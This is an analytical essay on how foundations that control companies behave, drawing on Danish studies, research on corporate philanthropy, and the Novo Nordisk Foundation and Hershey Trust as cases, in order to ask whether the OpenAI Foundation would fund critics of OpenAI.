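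Denmark is the best place to study foundations that own companies, because they control a quarter of its 100 largest. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes how these industrial foundations work. A founder irrevocably gives a foundation a controlling stake in the business, often near the end of his career. The foundation's directors usually choose their own successors, and no outsider can remove them except a regulator in extreme cases. They earn a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies earn, and receive no stock options. Their average age is 64, so few are likely to be motivated by future job prospects.

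Yet the companies these directors oversee are about as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen report that studies covering 1982 to 2008 found similar returns on equity at foundation-owned, family-owned and widely held Danish companies, with steadier earnings at the foundation-owned ones. Thomsen also lists a 2004 study that found no difference in stock returns after adjusting for risk.

The comparison may make the foundations look better than they are. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies and delist them, which removes them from the figures. Foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in. Foundation-owned companies may also have less capital to invest, which would raise their average return by forcing them to pick only their best projects. Even so, the evidence doesn't suggest that the directors are careless about money.

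*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with roughly 50,000 other Danish companies a year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies relied less on debt. Adjusted for size, profitability and industry, the share of their assets financed by equity was 11 percentage points higher than at other companies and 6 points higher than at family-owned ones. Managers of foundation-owned companies were also less likely to leave.

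The largest difference was in survival. Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies would last beyond age 40, compared with 10% of the others. Part of this gap is an artefact, because founders typically set up the foundation decades after starting the business, and a company that fails at age ten never becomes foundation-owned. But among companies that had reached age 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest. The study also counts a merger as a failure to survive, which raises the measured survival rate of companies whose owners refuse to sell.

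Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1 and covers investment, employment and finance, while other companies averaged 0.46. The difference is too small to support a claim that foundations plan much further ahead than other owners. Thomsen and colleagues also warn that cause and effect may run the other way, since a founder who already manages for the long term may be more likely to choose a foundation as the next owner.

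One of their results bears on how an owner would react to a costly campaign. Managers at all kinds of company became more likely to leave after a loss-making year, and the effect was stronger where a foundation was in control, though this difference disappeared when the comparison was limited to large companies. Patient owners evidently still respond to losses. If Danish foundation directors replace managers after a bad year, they would probably think carefully before funding a campaign that would cause losses.

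OpenAI's finances could make its Foundation even more cautious. The typical company in the Danish studies has little debt and funds much of its growth from its own profits, so it can absorb a setback. OpenAI has to keep raising money from investors, and a fall in its valuation could limit what it can afford to build.

### How close the foundation is to the managers

Danish foundations vary widely in how separate they are from their companies. In Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, the separation is a score from 0 to 6, which they worked out for 113 foundations and their companies over 2003 to 2008. A foundation scored a point for each of the following:

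- no more than two members of its board also sat on the company's board
- the company had other shareholders
- the company's shares traded on the stock exchange
- the foundation owned more than one company
- the foundation had a different address from the company
- its charter stated a general charitable purpose

Companies did better when their foundations kept more distance. Those that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.6% a year on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Returns were highest where some of the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter, also served the company (one person on a typical board of six). They were lower where nobody did or where many did. Some contact apparently helps the foundation stay informed.

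Hansmann and Thomsen think the gap is too large for separate boards to be the only cause. A successful company can more easily afford a separate foundation office or attract outside shareholders. They argue that history and accident decided much of the variation in arrangements, because few foundations had thought about the matter. This makes the comparison more informative than it would be if each foundation had picked the arrangement that suited it, though it is still far from an experiment.

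From 1988, Danish law let savings banks convert from associations into companies controlled by foundations. It required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board. Of 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some foundation-owned banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations. Parliament dropped the requirement in 2011.

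The OpenAI Foundation's board looks more like the banks' boards than those of the best-performing Danish foundations. If nobody has left, nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation would earn no points for board separation or for owning several companies. It would earn one because OpenAI has other shareholders, and another if OpenAI listed its shares.

More distance from the company would not necessarily make the Foundation friendlier to critics. Hansmann and Thomsen measure success by profit, and they think distance works by making directors see the company as an outside owner would. Such directors may find it easier to resist a chief executive who complains about a grant, but they may also watch the share price more closely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the directors think the company is for. If they see it as a means of benefiting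 humanity, distance should help them judge when it is doing harm.

Danish charters usually put the company ahead of charity. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, makes securing the company's future the foundation's purpose and provides for charitable gifts only to the extent that the foundation has achieved it. They suggest that directors identify with the founder and feel responsible for keeping his company successful. OpenAI's mission does not require the OpenAI Foundation's directors to preserve the company, although Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, sits on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

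Hansmann and Thomsen also tested something close to the exposure calculation. They expected foundations with a general charitable purpose to push harder for profit, in effect having "a profit motive", because profit would pay for the charity. Yet in the 2013 study, a charitable purpose explained less about a company's profitability than any of the other five features. A possible reason is that Danish foundations can reinvest all their income instead of giving it away. Whatever the explanation, the foundations' directors appear to look after the company for reasons other than the grants it funds. The OpenAI Foundation's directors might likewise care about the company's success even if they believed that a 1% fall would hardly affect their giving.

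A foundation may also use its control to make the company behave better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country comparison in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance measures while remaining financially competitive. If foundations cause that difference, they probably do so by choosing directors and approving plans, since the scores measure the company's own conduct. The scores don't show whether any of these foundations paid an outside critic.

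### Whether patrons tame the groups they fund

Even a foundation willing to fund advocacy against its own AI developer might change the movement it paid for. According to sociology's channelling thesis, patrons steer social movements towards moderate demands without having to order anyone to change course. A foundation chooses groups whose methods it finds respectable, and those groups can then hire staff, publish reports and get meetings with legislators. Radical groups have to rely on volunteers. Some tone down their demands in the hope of a grant, and others fade away. The movement may end up asking for less even if no single group has changed its mind.

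The usual reply is that foundations take up an issue only after volunteers and protesters have made it prominent, and that their money goes to groups that already exist. Grants then keep those groups going after the public has lost interest. On this view, funded groups are moderate because moderate groups are the ones that apply to foundations, or because their members have learned what legislators will accept, so taking away the money would leave the movement poorer but no more radical.

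What happened to Students for a Democratic Society after it lost its union grants fits the channelling thesis, while the independent organisers Nownes and Neeley describe fit the reply better. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grants, which nobody can observe directly.

An owner has a stronger reason to channel a movement than a diversified foundation does. Suppose one group wants better safety tests and another wants a two-year halt. The Ford Foundation might prefer the first group because it seems more realistic. The OpenAI Foundation might prefer it both for that reason and because, on the figures in the table, a halt would cost it almost 50 times as much. Both groups might welcome the first one's funding, since tests are better than nothing. But if the second group's best staff left for better-paid jobs at the first, the owner would have weakened the group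 whose demand would cost it most, without criticising it.

### Grantees that agree with their donors

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compares what charities said soon after receiving grants from corporate foundations with what the same charities said at other times, to detect the donors' influence. Anyone may comment on a regulation proposed by a US federal agency, and the agency has to consider the comments. The study matched most of the comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 with grants from foundations linked to companies in the S&P 500 and Fortune 500.

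A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given the charity money in the preceding year. The analysis compared each pair with itself over time, so this result does not just reflect some companies and charities always caring about the same subjects. About one in ten of the average company's comments were on a rule that a charity recently supported by its foundation also commented on.

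The charities also tended to agree with their donors. In a software comparison of the texts, a company's comment was more similar to those of its foundation's recent grantees than to those of other charities. The similarity was greatest in the year after a grant, even compared with the same pair's comments at other times. Bertrand and colleagues checked that the pairs were not using similar words to argue opposite sides.

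Agencies seemed to notice when a company and its recent grantee both commented on a rule. In those cases, the agency's explanation of the final rule resembled the company's comment more closely and was more likely to cite the company by name.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations, which resemble the two sides of the argument about channelling. Charities may change what they say in return for money, or companies may find charities that already agree with them and pay those charities to speak up at the right moment. The researchers can't rule out the second explanation, but they think it would require remarkably precise timing, because the same charity agreed with the company more after a grant than at other times, even within a narrow range of subjects.

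Regulators can be misled in either case. Suppose five charities support a weak rule and five oppose it, and a company pays only the rule's supporters to submit comments. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but the agency receives five comments for the rule and none against it. If it doesn't know about the grants, it may conclude that independent opinion favours the company.

The study gives one possible example of a recipient changing its mind. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave an unconditional $1 million grant to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the scientific evidence as "unclear". A single case can't prove that the gift caused the change. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, notes that the economists consider such grants practically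 undetectable by ordinary citizens and civil servants without detailed data.

If an owning foundation behaved in the same way, it would fund the company's allies instead of its critics. It would have a strong reason to, since by the same exposure calculation, a grant that raised OpenAI's value by 1% would make the Foundation $1.4 billion richer. So a regulator who hears from one of the Foundation's grantees has reason to be a little sceptical if the grantee wants a weaker rule for OpenAI, but can give the comment extra weight if the grantee wants a stronger one, because the funder stood to lose from it.

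### Giving that follows committee seats

Companies can also use charity to please politicians. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied 324 corporate foundations from 1998 to 2014. For each company and member of the House of Representatives, they counted the subjects the company lobbied on that the member's committees also handled. They then checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district when that number rose.

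Corporate foundations gave less to a district after its representative left Congress, and their giving recovered later, which makes sense if a newcomer has less influence at first. Donations from companies' political action committees, which give money to candidates' campaigns, followed the same pattern. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to get a corporate foundation's grant as a similar charity without one.

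The amounts can be small. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman who sat on the Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. The gift may have been innocent, but the study's argument depends on the pattern across thousands of districts and grants.

Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charity is political by assuming that all campaign giving is political. In their data, a 1% increase in their measure of overlapping subjects was associated with increases of about 0.64% in campaign contributions and 0.04% in charitable gifts. They divided the second number by the first to estimate that 6.3% of corporate charity is political. That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what the companies'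 political committees gave to candidates in a year.

The estimate depends on how committee seats affect each kind of giving. If a seat increases the return on campaign contributions twice as much as the return on charitable gifts, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The share is as high as 15.9% in other versions of the analysis. By any of these estimates, most corporate giving has no detectable connection with committee seats. That giving could still serve the company in other ways, such as by improving its reputation with customers.

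### What a direct test would need

None of these studies directly measures advocacy by a controlling owner against its own company. The Danish studies measure company performance, and the American ones cover foundations that companies set up and fund. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is closer to the American foundations because the company will own it. The OpenAI Foundation is formally closer to the Danish foundations, but most of its directors also run the company, so its grants could resemble those of a corporate foundation.

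Researchers could adapt the method of *Hall of Mirrors* to study the question directly. They would identify foundations that control companies and list the advocacy groups those foundations fund. They would then collect what each group and the related company told regulators about the same rules, and count how often the group asked for something the company opposed. Comparing a group's comments before and after a grant would show whether it became gentler towards the company. Making the same comparison for rules that did not affect the company would show whether the group had become gentler in general.

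The OpenAI Foundation's grants would be fairly easy to include, since American charities have to list grants of more than $5,000 on their public tax returns. Companies don't have to name the recipients of gifts they make directly. Unless Anthropic publishes its fund's grants, researchers may struggle to find out which groups to study.

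## The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The nearest large precedent for the OpenAI Foundation is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has voting control of the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In 2025 it awarded about 40 times as much in grants as the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the research it funds could reduce the company's sales, but none of its prominent grants went to a group that opposes the company. It overruled the company's directors in 2025 to try to restore growth.

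### From the Foundation to the company

In 1922 the Danish Nobel laureate August Krogh obtained the right to make insulin in Scandinavia. In return he promised that the drug would be affordable and that the profits would serve scientific and humanitarian purposes, according to pharmaphorum's *While diabetes & obesity fund Novo Nordisk, its Foundation funds their prevention*. The Foundation dates from 1924.

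The foundation now owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company with controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk and in Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microorganisms. In November 2024 Novo Holdings had 28.05% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.28% of its votes, according to Novo Nordisk. Its share of the votes is larger because it holds A shares, which carry about ten times as many votes per unit of capital as the publicly traded B shares. Its share of the capital is close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%.

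The Foundation's directors elect the board of Novo Holdings, which manages the shares and other investments. Separate staff handle the grants, but the same directors set the principles for owning the companies and make the grant decisions.

### A charter that protects the companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* list its first object as "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and Novonesis. Its other objects are to support medical research, diabetes research hospitals in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

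Funding a study that embarrassed Novo Nordisk might well fit these objects, since brief bad publicity does not destabilise a large company. Funding a campaign for a law that halved its prices would be much harder to defend. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do not face this obstacle.

The charter also prevents the Foundation from ending the conflict by selling its shares, as the Ford Foundation did. The Novo Nordisk Foundation may never sell its shares in Novo Holdings, and it must prevent Novo Holdings from selling A shares in either company. It can trade B shares freely, but they make up only about a seventh of its stake in Novo Nordisk. It may give up control only as part of a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if the directors think the business needs this to stay internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the directors and the Danish foundation authority must agree.

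Under Danish law, the Novo Nordisk Foundation is an enterprise foundation, another name for the industrial foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen study. The Foundation's *Who are we?* explains that the Danish Business Authority supervises it under the Danish Foundation Act. Each year the Foundation sends the authority a list of its grant recipients and the amounts. The authority can also require the directors to meet. The directors must vote unanimously to change the Foundation's objects, and any change must also meet the law's requirements.

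Denmark also has a governance code for foundations, which must follow its recommendations or explain why they don't. The code recommends that directors review their strategy and grant policy at least once a year. The Novo Nordisk Foundation reports in its *Recommendations on Foundation Governance* that it complies, and that its directors also discuss how to keep providing a stable basis for the companies.

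The directors serve one-year terms and choose new directors by a two-thirds vote. Employees also elect some directors, but those directors don't help nominate the others. So nobody outside the board can easily push it to fund the companies' critics. Because the regulator must hold the directors to a charter that protects the companies, it has a clearer reason to question a grant to those critics than the lack of one.

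### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded DKK 10.9 billion in grants in 2025, or about $1.7 billion at 6.5 kroner to the dollar, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Most of the grant money went to universities, hospitals and other research institutions in Denmark and the Nordic region. Another DKK 0.9 billion went into philanthropic investments. The Foundation's *2025 Year in Review* divides the combined DKK 11.8 billion into 5.7 billion for Denmark's life science research and industry, 3.3 billion for health and 2.8 billion for the green transition.

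Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a company that pays dividends. Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion in dividends from the two companies in 2025 and passed DKK 6 billion to the Foundation. It also had DKK 238 billion in other investments at year-end, enough on paper to cover grants at the 2025 level for more than 20 years. Its shares in the two companies were worth DKK 456 billion, so a 1% fall in both would have cost about DKK 4.6 billion, or five months of grants. The same fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake would have cost it 34 years of grants at the 2025 level.

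If financial exposure were the main thing that stops an owner from funding critics, the Novo Nordisk Foundation should find it fairly easy.

### Preventing obesity and helping rivals

The likeliest grants to cut into Novo Nordisk's market are for preventing obesity. pharmaphorum describes several, without giving the amounts. The Foundation funds LIGHTCom, a study of obesity programmes for adults that use no drugs, and long-running research on how obesity during pregnancy affects children's health. It also works with a Danish centre for childhood health. (The Foundation paid for the pharmaphorum correspondent's travel and lodging but did not review the article.)

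If LIGHTCom found a programme that worked as well as Wegovy, some patients would stop buying Wegovy. The study therefore counts as the mildest form of adverse advocacy, but it does not criticise the company's conduct, and the likely loss is small. Novo Nordisk sold DKK 289 billion of diabetes and obesity treatments in 2025. If prevention one day reduced that by 1%, the company would lose DKK 2.9 billion in annual sales, about a sixth of the increase in those sales from 2024 to 2025. According to pharmaphorum, obesity is so widespread that the conflict is more theoretical than practical.

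Rival treatments are a more direct threat. In June 2026 the Foundation committed DKK 450 million over six years to CardioMetabolic Bridge, which gives academics money, laboratories and industry advice to turn research on heart disease, obesity and diabetes into products, according to B.T.'s *Novo-fond vil hjælpe fedmeforskere med at få midler på markedet* (2026). One of those products might compete with Wegovy, though Novo Nordisk might also buy it. In Fierce Biotech's *Flush with Wegovy cash, Novo Nordisk's owner widens investment strategy beyond biotech*, the Foundation is neutral about who should develop the cell therapies it funds: "It could be Pfizer, it could be Novo, it could be anyone." If several drugs from CardioMetabolic Bridge went to Novo Nordisk's competitors, that would be good evidence that the Foundation's neutrality is sincere.

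Other large grants address the same diseases without threatening the company. In 2025 the Foundation awarded DKK 473 million to Capture, a clinical study of a type of heart failure linked to diabetes and obesity. It also promised the World Health Organization (WHO) up to DKK 380 million over four years, mainly to help countries deal with chronic diseases. *How Novo Nordisk’s profits are reshaping global health funding* (Green, 2026) points out that such grants may even increase sales, because better-trained health workers diagnose more people with conditions that Novo Nordisk treats.

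According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, its board either awards a grant itself or sets a framework within which a committee picks the recipients. In both cases, directors with a duty to keep the companies stable have approved the spending.

### Insulin and drug prices

The public's interest and the company's conflict most clearly over prices. T1International, which campaigns for people with type 1 diabetes, accuses Novo Nordisk of making insulin hard to afford through its pricing, its withdrawal of products and a lack of transparency. Chris Toavs of T1International told Green that if the Foundation wanted to do more for global health, it had "ample opportunity" to do so by lowering insulin's list prices. A Foundation spokesperson did not respond to Green's request for comment.

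Denmark has had its own dispute over the price of Ozempic. Doctors there began prescribing it for weight loss in 2022. Jens Juul Holst, a co-inventor of the drug, told Fortune (2024) that they "emptied all the money boxes in the entire public health system". In spring 2024, after months of public debate, Novo Nordisk cut Ozempic's Danish price by nearly a third.

An independent study of what health systems should pay for these drugs would have fitted the Foundation's scientific purposes. But none of the grants it highlights in its 2025 report concerns drug prices, and its work on access pays for training, research and health services. Its 2,206 grants that year may include a small study of prices. A grant to campaigners for lower prices, unlike one for a study, would go directly against the company's most important commercial interest. Novo Nordisk expected its sales to fall in 2026 mainly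 because of lower American drug prices, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings’ Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026).

Novo Nordisk itself is a large donor to diabetes care. It promised USD 200 million over 10 years (*Novo commits USD 200 million over 10 years*, 2026) to the World Diabetes Foundation, a separate charity that has also received grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. This money may help many patients, but none of it comes from an owner acting against its company.

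Some critics might refuse the Foundation's money. T1International has called on the WHO to refuse funding from drug companies, and counts the Foundation's grant among it, so it could hardly accept a grant from the Foundation itself. An owner that wanted to support its company's fiercest critics might have to give through an intermediary they trusted.

### Influence over research and policy

Some people who don't object to the company's prices worry about the Foundation's size. According to a headline in the Danish newspaper Finans, cited in the Wikipedia article *Novo Nordisk Foundation*, the Foundation pays for 10% of all public research in Denmark. At that scale, its choice of subjects affects what Danish scientists study.

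Uniavisen, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, describes an earlier dispute over one of the university's research centres. Birgitte Nauntofte, then the Foundation's director, had suggested to her former boss, the dean Ulla Wewer, that the university apply for money for a centre. The two then formed the committee that approved the centre's strategy and budget. A former staff representative called this the privatization of public research.

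Critics have since turned to national policy. In 2024 the Foundation promised DKK 10 billion to an agreement to make Danish farming less harmful to nature, on top of DKK 30 billion from the state. *Gavernes magt* (Politiken, 2026), by Anne Skorkjær Binderkrantz and three other researchers, describes this as the largest foundation grant in Danish history to that point. It reports that the grant took only a few weeks to settle, without public debate, and quotes a text message in which one of the Foundation's directors told a senior civil servant that an amount had been approved.

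The farming grant shows that the Foundation is willing to spend heavily on a contested public policy when another industry bears the burden of change. This makes the absence of similar spending on drug prices more significant.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader objection, that the mere possibility of the Foundation spending money in Denmark gives Novo Nordisk influence over politics and public opinion. Lewisohn replied in The Spectator that Cowen had the ownership backwards, since the Foundation controls the company. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a politician who hopes for a grant has a reason to favor the company regardless of which owns the other. Christoph Houman Ellersgaard, who researches Danish elites, told Fortune (2024) that policymakers showed "extreme political attentiveness" to Novo.

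The Foundation answers such concerns mainly by saying that its procedures are fair. It describes itself as independent of "any economic and political interests", which is hard to reconcile with its duty to provide a stable basis for two companies. Committees choose many of its recipients, and 16% of applications to its open competitions succeeded in 2025. But those competitions awarded DKK 3.1 billion, or 28% of that year's grants. Independent reviewers can also judge whether a diabetes study is well designed without helping to decide whether the money should go to diabetes research or to work on drug prices.

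This influence reaches research on foundations too. Steen Thomsen, whose studies with Henry Hansmann and others supply much of the evidence on Danish foundation-owned companies, is the Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor of Enterprise Foundations at Copenhagen Business School. Readers should know about this connection, but it doesn't show that the Foundation influenced his results, and some of them are unflattering to foundations that stay too close to their companies.

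### The 2025 board overhaul

Novo Nordisk was Europe's most valuable company in 2023, but it then lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly. In May 2025, after talks with the Foundation, Novo Nordisk's board announced it would replace the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer. Mike Doustdar took over as chief executive, and in September the company announced 9,000 job cuts.

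The Foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should sit on that board. Novo Nordisk (2025) said on 21 October that its directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Given the Foundation's majority of the votes, the directors called a shareholders' meeting. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors chose not to stand again.

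Shareholders met on 14 November and elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other candidates the Foundation had proposed. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, a Californian teachers' pension fund, voted against the Foundation's candidates, according to *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reports. The Foundation would have won by about 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had opposed it.

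The aim was commercial. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) asked Sørensen to help the new management regain "the company's growth momentum" and to find a chair who could lead the company into the 2030s. It did not mention the price of insulin or access to medicines. But the directors may believe that a healthy company is the best way to serve patients and pay for research, and their charter tells them to look after the company.

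Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company, which breaks the group's own governance principles. The Foundation acknowledges this and says he will stay for no more than two or three years. Madsen (2025) reports in *Forsker* that Martin Jes Iversen, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, thinks the Foundation has damaged the Danish model of foundation ownership. Shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March 2026 and added three directors, according to Walter (2026) in *Novo Nordisk-Aktie nur leicht im Minus*.

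The overhaul shows that a foundation with enough votes can defeat a company's directors within weeks. It also made the Foundation less likely to fund work against the company. Before the overhaul, if a Foundation director had wanted to fund a study of insulin prices, the company's chair would probably have complained. Now the company's chair would also chair the meeting that decides on the grant.

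### Grants after the fall in the share price

Novo Nordisk's shares lost nearly three quarters of their value between their 2024 peak and May 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ozempic* (2026), a Greek report that draws on CNN. Hardly any advocacy campaign could do as much damage. In February the shares fell 16.7% in one morning after the company's experimental obesity drug did worse in a trial than Eli Lilly's, as City AM's *Novo Nordisk shares tumble after drug trial falls short* reports. They fell another 7.7% on 21 September, when the company presented a new strategy, according to Garde-Strandberg's *Novo-aktien lukker med stort fald* (2026).

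The Foundation's grants and philanthropic investments rose from about DKK 10.1 billion to DKK 11.8 billion in 2025, even though the assets that Novo Holdings manages lost 34% of their value that year. The Foundation expected to award about DKK 11.9 billion in grants alone in 2026, 9% more than the year before.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants depend much more on the dividends its shares pay than on their price, since it may not sell most of its stake. Dividends depend on a company's current profits, while its share price depends on what investors expect later. Novo Nordisk still earned DKK 102 billion in 2025, and dividends from the two companies to Novo Holdings rose by DKK 2.4 billion.

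The increase can't continue indefinitely if profits fall. In 2025 the Foundation awarded DKK 2.8 billion more than it earned, which reduced its reserves. A lasting cut in drug prices would eventually reduce its giving, but a scandal that lowered the share price for a year would barely affect it.

Funding a critical study costs an owner in this position almost nothing financially. The Foundation's restraint must have other causes, most obviously its charter, which requires its directors to look after the company. That fits Hansmann and Thomsen's finding that Danish foundations care about their companies for reasons other than the grants those companies fund.

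### Applying the four questions

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a far more secure supply of its own money than the OpenAI Foundation does, because it receives dividends and has a large portfolio of other investments. It also controls Novo Nordisk, as it showed in 2025.

The Foundation has funded research that could cost the company money, but only by making its products less necessary or helping others compete with them. A foundation that cared only about sales would not pay for a study of how to treat obesity without drugs. But the Foundation has not visibly paid anyone to challenge the company's prices or conduct, or to lobby for a law that would restrict the company.

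There is no public record of Novo Nordisk objecting to a grant, so it is unknown whether the Foundation would keep funding work the company disliked. The clearest test would be a large grant for independent research on the price of insulin or Wegovy, with the researchers free to publish whatever they found. Renewing that grant after Novo Nordisk complained would be much better evidence of the Foundation's independence than any of its work on prevention.

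## The Hershey Trust

The Milton Hershey School Trust controls the American company that makes Hershey's chocolate and Reese's. Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which may support almost any scientific or humanitarian cause, the Trust may support only one boarding school. That restriction alone would stop it from funding advocacy against the company. When its trustees tried to sell the company in 2002, they learned that outsiders could also stop them from giving up control.

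### A chocolate fortune for one school

Milton Hershey made a fortune in caramel and a larger one in milk chocolate, and built the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, around his factory. He and his wife Catherine had no children, and in 1909 they founded a school for orphan boys (Klick and Sitkoff 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). In 1918, after Catherine's death, Hershey gave the school's trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later.

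The deed of trust placed the school permanently in the township that includes Hershey and prohibited spending the Trust's money on anything but the school. At first the school took only "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" aged four to eight. Later amendments opened it to girls, children of all races, teenagers up to 16, and children whose living parents cannot care for them adequately.

The Hershey Trust Company, which Milton Hershey also founded, manages the money as trustee. The school's managers come from the trust company's board, so the same people oversee the school and its investments. Klick and Sitkoff call all of them the trustees.

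The Trust has far more money than its task seems to require. In 2005 it held $8.8 billion, more than all but five American university endowments. The school it supports had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, and now has about 2,000.

### 79% of the votes

In March 2026 the Trust held 28.0% of The Hershey Company's shares and the trust company could cast 79.0% of the votes, according to The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). Nearly all the Trust's shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each. The federal limit on business holdings has not forced the Trust to sell shares because the tax code classes it as a supporting organisation, a kind of public charity that exists to serve other charities. Klick and Sitkoff note that Congress evidently created this exemption partly for the Hershey Trust.

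Three of the Hershey Company's 11 directors also sit on the trust company's board. One of them, Maria Kraus, chairs both boards, as Bret Taylor does at OpenAI and Lars Rebien Sørensen does at Novo Nordisk.

The Trust's votes can also hide what other shareholders think. In 2025, holders of ordinary shares cast 72% of their votes in favor of executive pay, but the combined result was 95%. A resolution on cocoa farming could lose by 79% to 21% if the Trust opposed it, even if every other shareholder supported it. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY* called for the company to report every result by share class.

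### The attempted sale of 2002

By July 2002, 57% of the Trust's $5.8 billion was in Hershey stock. The collapse of technology shares and of the energy company Enron had alarmed the trustees, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify. They considered selling some of their shares back to the company but decided to look for a buyer for the whole business. The Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on 25 July, and Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day.

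Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees the news with tears in his eyes and publicly disagreed with the trustees. Residents feared that a buyer would close the local factories. They held a rally on 2 August as part of a campaign called "Derail the Sale", and some put up signs that read "The Hershey Trust—An Oxymoron". Six former trustees also opposed the plan.

Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor that year, and both he and his Democratic opponent publicly opposed the sale. When the trustees refused to drop it, Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court on 12 August to require the court's approval for any deal. On 23 August he asked the court to forbid a sale while it considered the matter.

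The court heard the case on 3 September. Fisher's main witness, the former chief executive Richard Zimmerman, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close factories, probably starting with the main plant, which was nearly a hundred years old. The next day, the judge forbade the sale. He later explained that the sale would probably eliminate local jobs, and that the Trust didn't need it because its income had always exceeded the school's expenses.

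On appeal, Fisher conceded that the Trust was "imprudently" undiversified but argued that it did not need to sell immediately. He also argued that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so the trustees could not run this one in a way that harmed the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a charity achieves its own purpose, and that nothing in the deed made them responsible for the town's economy.

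The trustees met on 17 September to consider the bids while they waited for a ruling. The chewing gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The appeals court upheld the ban the next day, and Hershey's shares fell almost 12%, to $65.

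Fisher lost the election in November, after running advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. A week later he announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Their four replacements all came from central Pennsylvania.

### A law against selling control

Pennsylvania's governor signed a law on 6 November 2002, seven weeks after the trustees gave up on the sale. It requires a charity's trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business the charity owns. Trustees must also notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state before selling a controlling stake that the charity's founder donated.

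If the attorney general challenges the sale, the trustees need "clear and convincing evidence" that it is necessary to keep the company economically viable. They must also show that it is necessary to prevent a significant loss of the trust's assets or harm to its charitable purpose. A generous offer for a healthy company would probably fail this test, even if the money would educate thousands more children.

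This law would have made it hard for the Trust to accept the next large bid for Hershey. In 2016 Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, offered about $23 billion. Hershey's board rejected the offer on 30 June, and Mondelez gave up at the end of August.

The Trust can still diversify without giving up control. It keeps its ten-vote shares as long as it owns more than half of that class and at least 15% of all the company's shares. Based on the March 2026 share count, it could sell about 24 million more shares, worth roughly $4 billion in late November, and keep about 64% of the votes. So far it has sold much less. Its directly held ordinary shares fell from about 2.1 million in March to about 306,000 on 23 November, according to *Hershey Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report.

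### Whose interests the outsiders protected

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost the company's shareholders about $2.7 billion. The Trust lost about $850 million of that, equal to $62,000 for every worker at the company. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they found that news of the sale raised the company's value by more than 25% and that its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%.

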